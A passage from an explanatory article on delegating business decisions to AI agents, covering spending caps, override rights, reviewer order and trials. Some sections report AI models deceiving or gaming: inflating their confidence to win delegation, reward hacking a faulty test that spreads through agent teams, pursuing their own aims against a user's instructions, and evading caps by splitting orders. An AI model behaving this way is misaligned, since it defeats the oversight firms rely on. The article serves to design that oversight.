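| Total per day | $30,000 across all copies of the agent | The same error repeated thousands of times | One day's losses |
| Required escalation | Refusals and threats of legal action go to a person | Bad decisions in cases the firm knows are difficult | Difficult cases that look ordinary |

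Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on irreversible actions than on reversible ones. The 24-hour delay in the table makes a payment reversible for a day, which helps only if someone checks the queue in that time.

The payment system should enforce the cap and the list of allowed counterparties. If the firm only writes "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions, the limit depends on the agent following them every time.

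Firms also have to decide what happens when an agent reaches a limit. In the standard model, the delegate has nobody to escalate to, so it takes the largest permitted action. That can work for goodwill credits, since the agent can give $900 now and ask a person about the rest. It doesn't work for a purchasing agent that has a $10,000 cap and needs a $12,000 machine. The firm should tell the agent to escalate the purchase and check that it doesn't split the order in two or buy a worse machine for $9,900.

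In the standard case, credits at the cap are closer to the right amount than other credits are, with an average squared error one third as large. A reviewer who looks only at credits at the cap will therefore miss most of the loss. Large cases still need a person if one error could be very expensive, but the firm should also review a sample of ordinary cases within the limits.

Some small cases also need a person. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may carry out an instruction without question because it breaks no rule. They want agents to recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context and to ask a person to verify it. For example, thirty refunds of $190 to the same address would all pass a $200 cap, but an agent should stop well before the thirtieth.

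Few firms publish the limits they set, but Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, interviewed Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of Taktile, which sells decision software to banks and insurers. Wehmeyer described a limit on counterparties, a fixed rule that prevents approval if a customer's business is in a particular country. In insurance, an agent extracts the facts of a claim and compares them with the customer's coverage, and the insurer then applies its own rules. Routine claims go through automatically, and unusual ones go to a person. This is weak evidence of how common such limits are, because Wehmeyer has a product to sell and named no bank or insurer.

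In a third example, from retail, Walmart uses agents from Pactum AI to automate "a large tail of supplier negotiations", according to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026). If people still negotiate with the biggest suppliers, Walmart is also limiting the agents' counterparties, which keeps the agents away from the contracts where a mistake would cost most.

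Trumpler and colleagues distinguish authority (which decisions an agent may make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). If a purchasing agent has a $10,000 limit but asks about every order, it has plenty of authority and little autonomy. In their simulated supply chain, autonomy was only weakly linked to costs overall, but more of it helped the companies nearer the factory and harmed those nearer the customer. A range that suits one department therefore may not suit another.

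### Why a cap per action needs a cap on the total

Under the $900 cap, 80% of credits are still $100 too high. Over 1,000 credits, the travel company overpays by $80,000 on average, even though no credit exceeds the cap.

Fraud can make this much worse. The refund desk receives 400 claims a day and pays an average of $60 per claim, or $24,000 a day. Suppose fraudsters discover a doctored photograph that the AI agent always accepts, and submit 10,000 claims overnight for $200 each. If the only limit is a cap on each refund, the agent could pay out $2 million. A daily limit of $30,000 would stop it after 150 refunds.

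The daily refund total has to cover all copies of the agent combined, because ten copies with $30,000 each could pay out $300,000. Each refund also needs its own cap, or the agent could give the whole day's money to one customer. If fraudsters use up the total, honest customers have to wait, so someone should be alerted as soon as it is reached.

A limit on the total can also correct ordinary overpaying. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011) studies a principal who hands over many decisions at once and knows that the delegate has a constant bias, but not its size or direction. The rule that does best in the worst case fixes the total and lets the delegate divide it freely. For example, a supervisor might have to share out a bonus pool of exactly $150,000.

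To see why, suppose the goodwill agent has exactly $50,000 for 100 credits and reads all the complaints first. It would like to add $100 to every credit, but the total is fixed. By its own standards, it does best by giving larger credits to the customers with better claims, which is also what the company wants. Its bias therefore doesn't affect how it divides the money, and the same would be true if the bias were $300 per credit.

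Errors remain because complaints are worse on some days than on others. With N credits a day, the loss is 1/(12N), which is 0.0083 for ten credits and 0.00083 for 100. At ten credits, the fixed total does slightly better than the best cap for a $100 bias. At 100, its loss is less than a tenth of the cap's, and a typical credit is off by about $29.

This depends on the complaints being independent. If a storm cancels every flight, all 100 customers may deserve $800, and a $50,000 budget would underpay all of them. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) finds that caps on a set of decisions come close to the ideal when there are many independent decisions. Budgets also suit goodwill credits better than refunds that the law requires.

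A fixed total works poorly if the agent's bias isn't constant. For example, an agent that gives everyone $500 can meet the budget without using any of its information. If the agent tends to make credits too similar or too extreme, Frankel's 2011 paper suggests fixing their spread as well as their total. Alternatively, the agent could only rank the complaints, with the company deciding in advance how much credit each rank gets.

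### When the firm doesn't know the bias

A cap of 1 − d is best when the firm knows d, d is the same in every case, and only one dimension matters. None of these conditions is likely to hold exactly for an AI agent, partly because its objectives are often unclear.

Not knowing the size of the bias adds little to the average loss. Suppose the goodwill agent is equally likely to aim $100 or $300 too high. The best single cap is about $776, which gives an average loss of 0.033. The average loss would be 0.031 if the company knew the bias and set the cap to match, and 0.050 with no cap. The company should set a slightly stricter cap when it is unsure of the bias, since the best cap for a known bias of $200, the average of the two, would be $800.

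Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, proves that one cap for everyone is best in this situation if large errors are sufficiently worse than small ones, as with squared losses. If the loss rises only in proportion to the error, the principal can sometimes do better by offering delegates a choice of ranges, because those with different biases will choose differently. But delegates must know their own bias and act on it, and a firm can't count on software to do that.

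Not knowing whether the agent aims too high or too low is a bigger problem, because a cap doesn't stop it from paying too little. The company can add a floor. With a cap of $900 and a floor of $100, the loss is 0.0087 whether the agent aims $100 too high or $100 too low. In each case, the limit on the opposite side never affects what the agent pays.

Limits are harder to set when an agent controls more than one thing, since an agent that can't give a larger credit might give a free upgrade instead. *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015) studies a delegate who divides a fixed budget among several categories, each with its own cap or floor. The best policy sometimes limits a category where the delegate and the person delegating have no conflict of interest. Suppose an AI agent divides a building's maintenance budget and favours cleaning because tenants notice it. Even if the agent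 has no bias about safety inspections, the owner might need to set a floor on inspection spending to keep the agent from shifting that money to cleaning.

Some errors, such as misread invoices or credits to the wrong customer, have no consistent direction. Limits restrict how much the firm can lose from these errors, though they don't improve the agent's choices. If the agent may pay out $30,000 a day and nobody checks the payments for three days, it can pay out at most $90,000. The firm can calculate this maximum without knowing anything about the agent's bias. If $90,000 is too much, the firm can lower the daily limit or check more often. The calculation covers only payments, so the firm needs separate limits on which records the agent can delete and whom it can write to.

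## Decide who may overrule whom and test the choice

Even within its permitted range, an AI agent will make choices that a person would change. A team leader who turns a proposed $140 refund into a $100 voucher has overridden the AI agent. Software can also have the right to overrule a person, for example by blocking a payment that the team leader approved.

An override helps if whoever makes it knows something the other party doesn't, and does harm if it comes from bias or a mistake. Helpful and harmful overrides can look identical. A hiring manager who rejects the top-scoring applicant may have learned in the interview that the applicant hates telephone work, or may simply prefer someone who supports the same football team.

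*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) models a manager whose choices depend partly on how good a worker is for the firm and partly on something else, such as a shared hobby or a false impression from the interview. In the model, managers overrule a hiring test more often when they have better information, but also when they are more biased, so the override rate alone doesn't show which is the cause. A firm can find out by looking at how the hires turn out. If managers overrule the test only when they know better, those who do it most should end up with the best workers.

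### Three ways to test an override right

The cleanest test is to honour some overrides and ignore others at random. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran this test at a car-parts retailer. An algorithm flagged underperforming products for removal from the stores, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others picked at random.

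The trial covered more than 30,000 products. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But on products new to the market, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. A retailer that looked only at the average would have abolished the right to override and lost that gain.

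A firm can also give the right to overrule to some people and not to others. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit and use a credit-scoring firm's model to set each customer's limit. In late 2018, about half of the companies, chosen at random, got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The companies with the slider didn't lend more in total, but they made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that became overdue fell 13% more than at the other companies.

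The companies without the slider could often depart from the model too, though some needed a senior manager's approval. The experiment therefore measured the value of extra discretion. Two months is also a short time to judge credit risk.

If a firm can't run an experiment, it can compare people who override often with people who seldom do. Hoffman and colleagues did this at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers followed 91,000 people whom 445 managers hired after the firms introduced the test.

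A fair comparison of managers has to account for the applicants each could choose from. Say a manager has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs and hires one of each. The manager passed over two greens to hire the yellow applicant, which counts as two exceptions. If the manager had hired both yellows, each would have been chosen over three greens, for the maximum of six exceptions. This manager's exception rate is therefore two out of six, or 33%.

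Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. But managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about six days on the median stay of 99. Their hires weren't noticeably more productive per hour, so the managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

This evidence is weaker than what an experiment would provide. Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The pattern held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely.

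### The outcomes nobody sees

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Suppose an AI agent approves 100 loans, a loan officer cancels 20 of them, and four of the other 80 default. If the lender had made all 100 loans, anywhere from four to 24 might have defaulted. The officer can keep believing that all 20 cancellations were right because the lender will never have repayment records for those applicants.

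American bail judges create the same gap. They decide whether a defendant stays free before trial, often after seeing a risk score with a recommendation. If the judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this by studying a large mid-Atlantic city where cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so each judge saw similar defendants.

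To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that, among defendants with risk scores below some cut-off, judges who release 80% see misconduct among 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it among 11%. Extending the line through these two points to a 100% release rate gives 12%, which estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below the cut-off. That rate is the benchmark for any judge who releases as many defendants overall as the algorithm would but picks different ones. The number released must be the same because a judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct for that reason alone.

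On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

A firm can copy this method if it assigns cases to reviewers by rota, but not if the experienced reviewers choose their own cases. A simpler way to see some of the missing outcomes is to track applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later, as Hoffman and colleagues did. Greens passed over for a red applicant later stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be chance.

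*A Brave New World of Hiring* tracked applicants' later outcomes in the labour market and found that an AI assessment predicted their success much better than recruiters did. A lender could test its refusals by approving a few refused applicants at random. If it lends $1,000 each to 50 of them and 15 default, it loses at most $15,000 and learns that 35 applicants it would otherwise have refused repaid their loans.

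The firm also has to count both the bad claims approved and the good claims refused. A reviewer may catch more bad claims than the AI agent just by refusing more claims overall. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) compares humans and algorithms on the share of bad cases they catch and the share of good cases they wrongly flag. If the algorithm can be set to catch as many bad cases as the human with fewer false alarms, it is better on average. If it catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms, the firm has to weigh the harm of a missed bad case against the harm of a false alarm before it can choose.

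### When overrides helped

The car-parts buyers did well on new products because they could talk informally with parts makers and get information that the algorithm lacked. Dealers do the repairs while a car is under warranty, so the parts makers who supply them learn which new parts are selling before other retailers do.

The lenders' slider helped only with private companies that had no social media accounts. For listed companies and for private ones with accounts, the model did just as well alone. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested an algorithm that replaced managers in assigning cases to analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The share of cases finished on time fell by five percentage points. The managers had been using their discretion to match cases and analysts.

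A case's difficulty isn't enough reason to assign it to a person. In a randomized experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, with 6.8% fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones, especially where their interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. A complicated loan file gives a person no advantage if the algorithm has all the same information.

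Some people also override much better than others. The bail judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the rest, so a firm can't assume that its most senior reviewers are the best people to hold the right to override. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

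If 20 reviewers resembled those judges, about two should keep the right to override. The firm would need to test its choice of reviewers on new cases, because a reviewer can perform best in one period by luck.

Whether an override counts as good can depend on what the firm measures. When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records than those without, but their total orders grew much more. They may have accepted late payers to win business, which a model trained only to predict late payment would never do. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports lower credit risk overall and more orders.

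The number of overrides depends partly on how the firm treats the people who make them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, apparently because it changed the consequences judges could face for their decisions. A reviewer who has to justify overrides but not approvals is in a similar position, and will let some errors through to avoid the paperwork. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

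### From scores to AI agents

The studies of hiring managers, merchants, lenders and judges all concern older prediction tools, which produced a colour, a forecast or a score. None could talk to a customer or act on its output, so the studies' methods carry over to AI agents better than the percentages they report.

The information that only people have may also shrink. Costello and colleagues found that lenders who departed far from the model's limit for a customer were more likely to have written a comment about that customer. The 2018 scoring model may have made little use of such comments, but a language model can read thousands of them. A firm should therefore expect its reviewers to lose some of their advantage once the AI agent can read their notes, and should test again at that point.

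The largest recent field experiment with a language-based system varied who gathered information but left the decision with people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025).

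Applicants interviewed by the AI agent were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier version of *Voice AI in Firms* reports that they were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. Since the last two figures are almost equal, the extra recruits seem to have been about as likely as the others to stay that long.

However, technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. People made the hiring decisions in every group, so the experiment can't show whether they should have kept the right to decide.

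A Chinese small-business lender has tried all three obvious ways to divide loan decisions between people and AI. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, reports that loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020 and an AI model decided alone from 2021 until mid-2023. Now the model processes each application before a loan officer makes the final decision. The company's decision to bring its loan officers back suggests it missed something about them. But comparing default rates across the three periods wouldn't isolate their contribution, since the economy and the applicants changed too. A firm that gives an AI agent a decision everywhere on the same day will have the same problem.

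### Whole cases or joint decisions

Giving a person the right to override the AI agent in every case assumes that two opinions are better than one. Suppose a claims desk gets 1,000 yes-or-no cases, 800 routine and 200 unusual. The agent is right in 90% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones. A person is right in 80% of each and makes errors independently of the agent.

| Arrangement | Right decisions | Cases a person handles |
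|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 800 | 1,000 |
| AI agent decides everything | 840 | 0 |
| Both decide, and each wins half of the disagreements at random | 820 | 1,000 |
| AI agent decides routine cases, person decides odd ones | 880 | 200 |
| Both decide, and whoever is right always wins | 968 | 1,000 |

A joint decision could be far better than any other arrangement, but only if the person knows when to overrule the AI agent and when to defer to it. Without that skill, the person's good and bad overrides largely cancel out, and the firm pays for 1,000 reviews to get a worse result than the agent's alone. Splitting the cases needs less skill, because someone only has to recognize an odd case, and software can often do that from the claim itself.

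Joint decisions also suffer if the person sees the AI's answer first. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) studies an algorithm that passes a shortlist to a person, who picks one item. If the person starts from the algorithm's ranking and adds only their own errors, the pair choose the best item less often than the algorithm would alone. The proof covers any shortlist that omits at least one item and any level of accuracy. A person who ranks the items independently can still help.

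The evidence mostly favours splitting cases between people and AI. Splitting gave the best accuracy in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, and in the radiology experiment, showing radiologists AI predictions didn't improve their average performance. Both experiments tested classification, where each case has a right answer. Two opinions may be more useful for choosing a strategy or wording an apology, where a second person can suggest something new.

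A firm can also split a single case between an AI and a person. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting an AI assess each factor in a decision and asking a person only about those that could change the outcome. For example, suppose a supplier needs 70 points to qualify and the only doubtful item is worth ten. Nobody needs to check that item if the AI agent gives the supplier 92 points, but someone should if it gives 74.

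### Who should go last

When several parties review the same case, the firm has to choose their order, and whoever goes last can overrule everyone else. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) gives a rule for choosing it. Each decider's score is the share of wrong decisions it corrects divided by the share of good decisions it spoils. The decider with the highest score goes last, because the last decider's errors are the only ones that no later decider can fix.

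Suppose a person corrects 40% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of good ones, for a score of 8. An AI agent corrects 60% and spoils 2%, for a score of 30, so it should go last. The table shows how many of 1,000 decisions are wrong at the end, for two different starting points:

| Who reviews | 100 wrong at the start | 200 wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 200 |
| Person only | 105 | 160 |
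| AI agent only | 58 | 96 |
| AI agent, then person | 82 | 103 |
| Person, then AI agent | 60 | 81 |

Putting the AI agent last results in 22 fewer errors in each column. This difference doesn't depend on how many decisions were initially wrong, as long as each party's rates stay the same whatever the other has done.

The rule determines the order but not whether both should take part. In the first column, the AI agent does best without the person. The person's score of 8 means they break even when there are eight good decisions for each bad one, because they spoil 5% of good decisions and fix 40% of bad ones. With 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, there are nine good decisions for each bad one, so the person spoils more than they fix. With 200 errors, there are only four, so the person is useful. In that case, at $2 per review, the person costs $2,000 and prevents about 15 errors, or roughly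 $132 per error.

The rates also depend on effort. Zhong finds that early deciders should put in less effort and concentrate on correcting errors, while later ones should put in more and concentrate on not adding new ones. A firm that moves a reviewer from last place to first should therefore remeasure that reviewer's rates.

Copying is a bigger problem. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models AI reviewers that sometimes repeat the earlier decision instead of judging for themselves. If the AI agent in the table copied the person half the time, it would correct 30% of errors and spoil 1% of good decisions. Its score would still be 30, but it would leave 120 errors in the second column instead of 81, so the firm should look at the correction rate as well as the score. The model also covers AI agents that all make the same mistakes, in which case a second copy adds nothing.

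Many firms won't let software reverse a manager's decision, and in some cases the law forbids it. *Recursive Organization Improvement* describes a compromise called a gate, in which a proposal stands if the reviewers agree with it and otherwise goes to a separate person. In the second column, the first person leaves 160 errors. The AI agent objects to 96 of them and to 17 good decisions. If a second person gets 90% of those 113 cases right, about 75 errors remain. That is slightly fewer than if the AI agent had the final say, and it takes only 113 extra human decisions.

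### A trial the firm can run

Suppose a bakery chain has an AI agent that proposes the evening price of unsold bread, and store managers can change it. To decide whether managers should keep that right, the chain can ignore the evenings when the manager and the agent agree, since the right makes no difference then.

Each evening, the chain picks two similar stores where the manager's price differs from the AI agent's. Software flips a coin to decide which store uses its manager's price and which uses the agent's. For each store, the chain then takes the money earned from leftover bread, subtracts the cost of throwing away what doesn't sell, and divides by the number of loaves left when the price changed. The price that earns more per loaf wins that evening.

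The chain should decide when the test will stop before starting it. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they seem convincing makes a false positive more likely. Five checks raise the chance of one from 5% to about 14% in an ordinary test. A test that Abraham Wald published in 1945 accounts for checking after every result.

Suppose the chain wants to distinguish managers who win 60% of the evenings from managers who win 40%, with at most a 5% chance of error. Each win multiplies the odds in the winner's favor by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), and the chain needs odds of at least 19 to 1 (95% to 5%). A lead of seven evenings gives odds of about 17 to 1 and a lead of eight gives about 26 to 1, so the chain stops when one side is eight evenings ahead.

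If the managers really win 60% of the time, this takes 37 evenings on average. If the two sides are equally good, it takes 64 on average but could take much longer, so the chain should also stop after 120. By then the difference is probably too small to matter, and the right can go to the AI agent, which saves the managers' time. An approval that only adds delay isn't worth keeping, as some of the procurement monitors in Punjab showed.

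Counting wins gives a $2 gain the same weight as a $200 loss, so the chain should also compare total earnings. If the managers win most evenings but earn less overall, a few very bad prices are probably responsible, and a price floor may be better than removing the right. The trial should stop if any price costs a store more than, say, $300 in one evening.

The trial itself can change how people decide. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines this problem. Managers who know that a coin will cancel half of their overrides may stop looking out of the window to see who is still in the street. To measure the value of the right to override when managers can rely on it, the chain can randomly assign twenty stores to two groups for three months, letting every override stand in ten stores and none in the other ten. This trial takes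 longer, but its results include the effect on managers' effort.

If the chain expects managers to do better with some products than others, it should say so in advance and keep separate tallies. Costello and colleagues had no registered plan for the groups of borrowers they compared, and they acknowledge that choosing groups afterwards can produce patterns that are due only to chance. If the managers finish eight evenings ahead on new kinds of bread and eight behind on the standard loaf, they should be able to overrule the AI agent only on the new bread.

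## Check the assumptions that fail when the delegate is an AI

A trial shows how well an AI agent did on the cases the firm tested. To judge how it will do with more authority or on unfamiliar cases, the firm has to rely on theory, and economists developed that theory for people. Five of its assumptions are doubtful when the delegate is software:

| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Authority motivates the delegate | The case for giving subordinates the final say, or for supervising them lightly |
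| The firm knows what the delegate wants | Approving proposals unread, and setting a cap to match the delegate's bias |
| A delegate who doesn't know the answer holds back | Estimates of what a well-informed delegate is worth |
| Errors are independent | Sample audits and second opinions |
| There is one principal | The firm's control over a right it has delegated |

The first failure makes an AI agent easier to supervise than a person. The other four mostly make it riskier.

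### Authority doesn't make software work harder

Athey and colleagues found that a firm may have to give a person the final say to keep them working hard, but an AI agent has no wage or career to work for. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, but that developers can design an AI agent's objective so that it doesn't shirk.

This changes the result of the purchasing example, where the boss knows the market in half of cases and the buyer's favourite supplier saves the firm $95 instead of $100. Formal authority led the human buyer to investigate 75% of cases instead of 50%, which saved the firm another $10 per purchase. If an AI agent replaces the buyer and investigates 75% of cases whether or not it has authority, the firm saves $83.75 per purchase when the agent has authority and $85.63 when the boss keeps it. Delegating therefore costs the firm $1.88 per purchase.

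To save the boss's time, the firm might still give the AI agent authority. If the agent goes first and its choices stand, the boss investigates only the quarter of purchases that the agent can't settle. Giving the agent authority then pays if each of the boss's investigations costs more than $2.50. If the delegate were a person, the firm would also count the extra effort that person would make because they had authority.

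The argument for light supervision also fails, because checks don't discourage software. But *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that language models' behaviour does respond to contracts and to whether anyone can observe it. In one experiment, models chose how much costly effort to make, and those that deliberated longer came closer to what economic theory predicts.

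*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in simulated markets for expert services such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A mechanic who earns more on big repairs has a reason to recommend them, and a sensible customer allows for that. The GPT-5.1 agents ignored these incentives when setting prices and regularly offered deals that would lose customers money on average. Without liability, markets where the parties met only once largely broke down.

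A firm therefore can't assume that an AI agent will respond to incentives as a person would, or that it won't respond at all. The firm can test this by running the agent twice on the same 500 old claims, telling it in the instructions for only one run that a person will check every answer. If the error rate is 5% both times, supervision probably makes little difference to the agent's work. If the rate falls to 3% when the agent is told about the checks, results from checked cases will understate its error rate on unchecked ones.

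### Aims that training leaves uncertain

In the models, the principal knows α (congruence) and d (bias). A firm can make a fair guess at both when the delegate is human. A sales manager on commission wants sales, and a department head probably wants a bigger department.

An AI agent's training is a weaker guide to how it will behave. According to Hadfield and Koh, developers usually train a model to predict the next word in a text, then adjust it towards answers that human evaluators would score highly or that fit a set of written principles. The company that supplies it may add instructions that users can't see. None of these steps gives the model the aim "do what this firm wants". Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model also began suggesting that a user with marital problems hire an assassin, which nobody would expect of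 a programmer who had learned to write bad code.

Contracts with people are incomplete too, and they work partly because employees fill the gaps with shared norms. Suppose a manager tells a refund clerk to keep this month's refunds below $750,000, and the total reaches $748,000 on the 29th. The clerk knows that the manager doesn't want two days of valid claims refused, and asks what to do. An AI agent may well do the same, but the firm has to test whether it does.

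Training a model on evaluators' scores could also teach it to please whoever scores it instead of the people it works for. A refund agent with this tendency would do well on whatever the firm scores, so the firm should also check a measure that nobody has used to train or score the agent, such as how many customers dispute their refunds three months later.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described case studies in which models pursued their own aims against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or trying to steer a human coworker. These were simulated deployments, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how often a firm would encounter it.

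Even a small chance that an AI agent has a harmful goal makes the right to overrule it more valuable. That right is worth Ee(1 − α)B per case. If the reviewer knows the facts in 20% of cases (E), the agent knows them in 90% (e), B is $100 and α is 0.9, the right is worth $1.80. If there is also a 10% chance that the agent is pursuing something that costs the firm $100 per case, the average α drops to 0.71 and the right is worth $5.22. The firm should therefore keep the right to overrule on more decisions than the agent's good record alone would suggest. It should also prefer limits that hold whatever the agent's goal is, such as a cap on the daily total.

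### Acting on a guess

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a delegate who has learned nothing proposes nothing, so the only harm to the firm is a missed opportunity. An AI agent that has learned nothing may give a plausible answer anyway and act on it.

Take an AI agent that knows the right action in 90% of cases, and let each right action be worth 1. If it does nothing in the other 10%, it is worth 0.9 per case. If it acts in half of them and loses 5 on average each time, it is worth 0.9 − (0.05 × 5), or 0.65. Here are some variations:

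| Share of cases it knows | What it does in the rest | Value per case |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Holds back | 0.90 |
| 90% | Acts in one in ten | 0.85 |
| 95% | Acts in half | 0.825 |
| 70% | Holds back | 0.70 |
| 90% | Acts in half | 0.65 |

A delegate that knows the answer only 70% of the time but admits when it doesn't is worth more than the AI agent that guesses. Getting the agent to guess less can also be worth more than increasing its knowledge. Halving the number of cases where it doesn't know the answer adds 0.175, while cutting its guesses from half of those cases to a tenth adds 0.20.

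A confidence cut-off that stopped every guess would probably stop some good actions too. In this example, it would be worthwhile as long as it stopped fewer than about 28% of the good actions, even if the stopped cases were worth nothing. Stopped cases are usually worth something, since a person can settle them.

Researchers who study AI advice call holding back "abstention". *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) says that designers may want an AI to abstain when its answer would be very uncertain, lack evidence or cause harm. It adds that users interpret an abstention based on the reason they are given, and that some would rather always get advice and judge it themselves. A refund agent that passes a case on should therefore say why, for example that it found no order record. Otherwise a hurried team leader may tell it to stop asking.

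The cut-off also depends on the agent reporting its confidence honestly. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told an AI agent its true chance of being right on each task and let it choose what confidence to report to a user, who then decided whether to delegate. The agent earned a fee if the user delegated. Where game theory predicts that an agent will always report high confidence, this one did so about 72% of the time when its true chance was low. The shortfall from 100% seems to come from the agent underestimating how willing users were to delegate and how secure its reputation was, rather than from honesty.

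A firm can check the agent's reported confidence against results, as in the fact-checking experiment. It should also avoid scoring the agent on how many cases it closes, since that rewards the agent for claiming to know the answer.

Whether the company that runs the AI agent can be relied on to prevent guessing may depend on how much its customers' future business is worth. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models companies that buy answers from AI models, check them in private and resell them. Customers in the model leave for good after a false answer, which gives the company a reason to check. Leaving out the discount for later income, a check is worth making if it costs less than the reduction in the error rate multiplied by the value of the customer's future business. A 10-cent check that cuts errors from 5% to 2% is therefore worth making only for customers whose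 future business is worth more than $3.33.

Iyidogan and Ozkes find that companies check answers more, and charge more, when more of their customers have a lot to lose from an error. In their numerical example, the companies also switch to a more expensive AI model that starts with fewer errors once high-stakes customers make up about a quarter of the market. But their analysis assumes that customers notice every false answer. A shop may not notice a wrong refund for months, if ever, and until it does, it can't punish the company for the error. They also take the AI's authority as given, so their analysis covers how carefully a company checks answers but not which cases its agent should decline.

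The firm can measure how often the AI agent guesses by giving it 50 old claims with the order records removed. If the agent settles 25 of them anyway, it acts on a guess about half the time when the order record is missing. The agent shouldn't get the final say on cases where wrong guesses are expensive until that rate is much lower.

### Errors that arrive together

Suppose copies of an AI agent make 1,000 decisions a day and each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the firm gets ten on an average day and hardly ever more than 20. If every copy has the same flaw and it shows up on one day in 100, the firm still averages ten errors a day, but it gets 1,000 on that one day and none on the other 99.

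A firm with enough staff to correct 50 errors a day would never notice a problem in the first case. In the second, it has a 63% chance of at least one disastrous day within 100 days. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying the same AI agent within and between firms produces mistakes that don't average out. Their example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion of share value in 15 minutes.

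Human errors can be related too, as when a bad manual misleads all the clerks who learned from it. But 20 clerks rarely misread a new type of invoice in exactly the same way on the same morning.

The estimate that about 450 clean audits can establish a low error rate holds only if errors are independent. If errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, 450 audits from one day give about as much information as ten independent ones. The firm should therefore spread its audits over many days and types of claim.

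Second opinions are also less useful when the agents make the same mistakes. If three AI agents each err independently in 1% of cases, a majority vote is wrong about three times in 10,000. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 100 times in 10,000, so the firm gains nothing by paying for the other two. Using a different model for half of the cases doesn't change the average number of errors, but it limits the damage from a flaw in one model to 500 decisions a day.

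AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test. Only code that the instructions forbade could pass that test. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw cheating that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. At these rates, an average of 0.7 out of ten agents would cheat when working separately. In a team of ten, if one agent cheated, the check accepted it and the other nine saw it, an average of about 9.5 would cheat.

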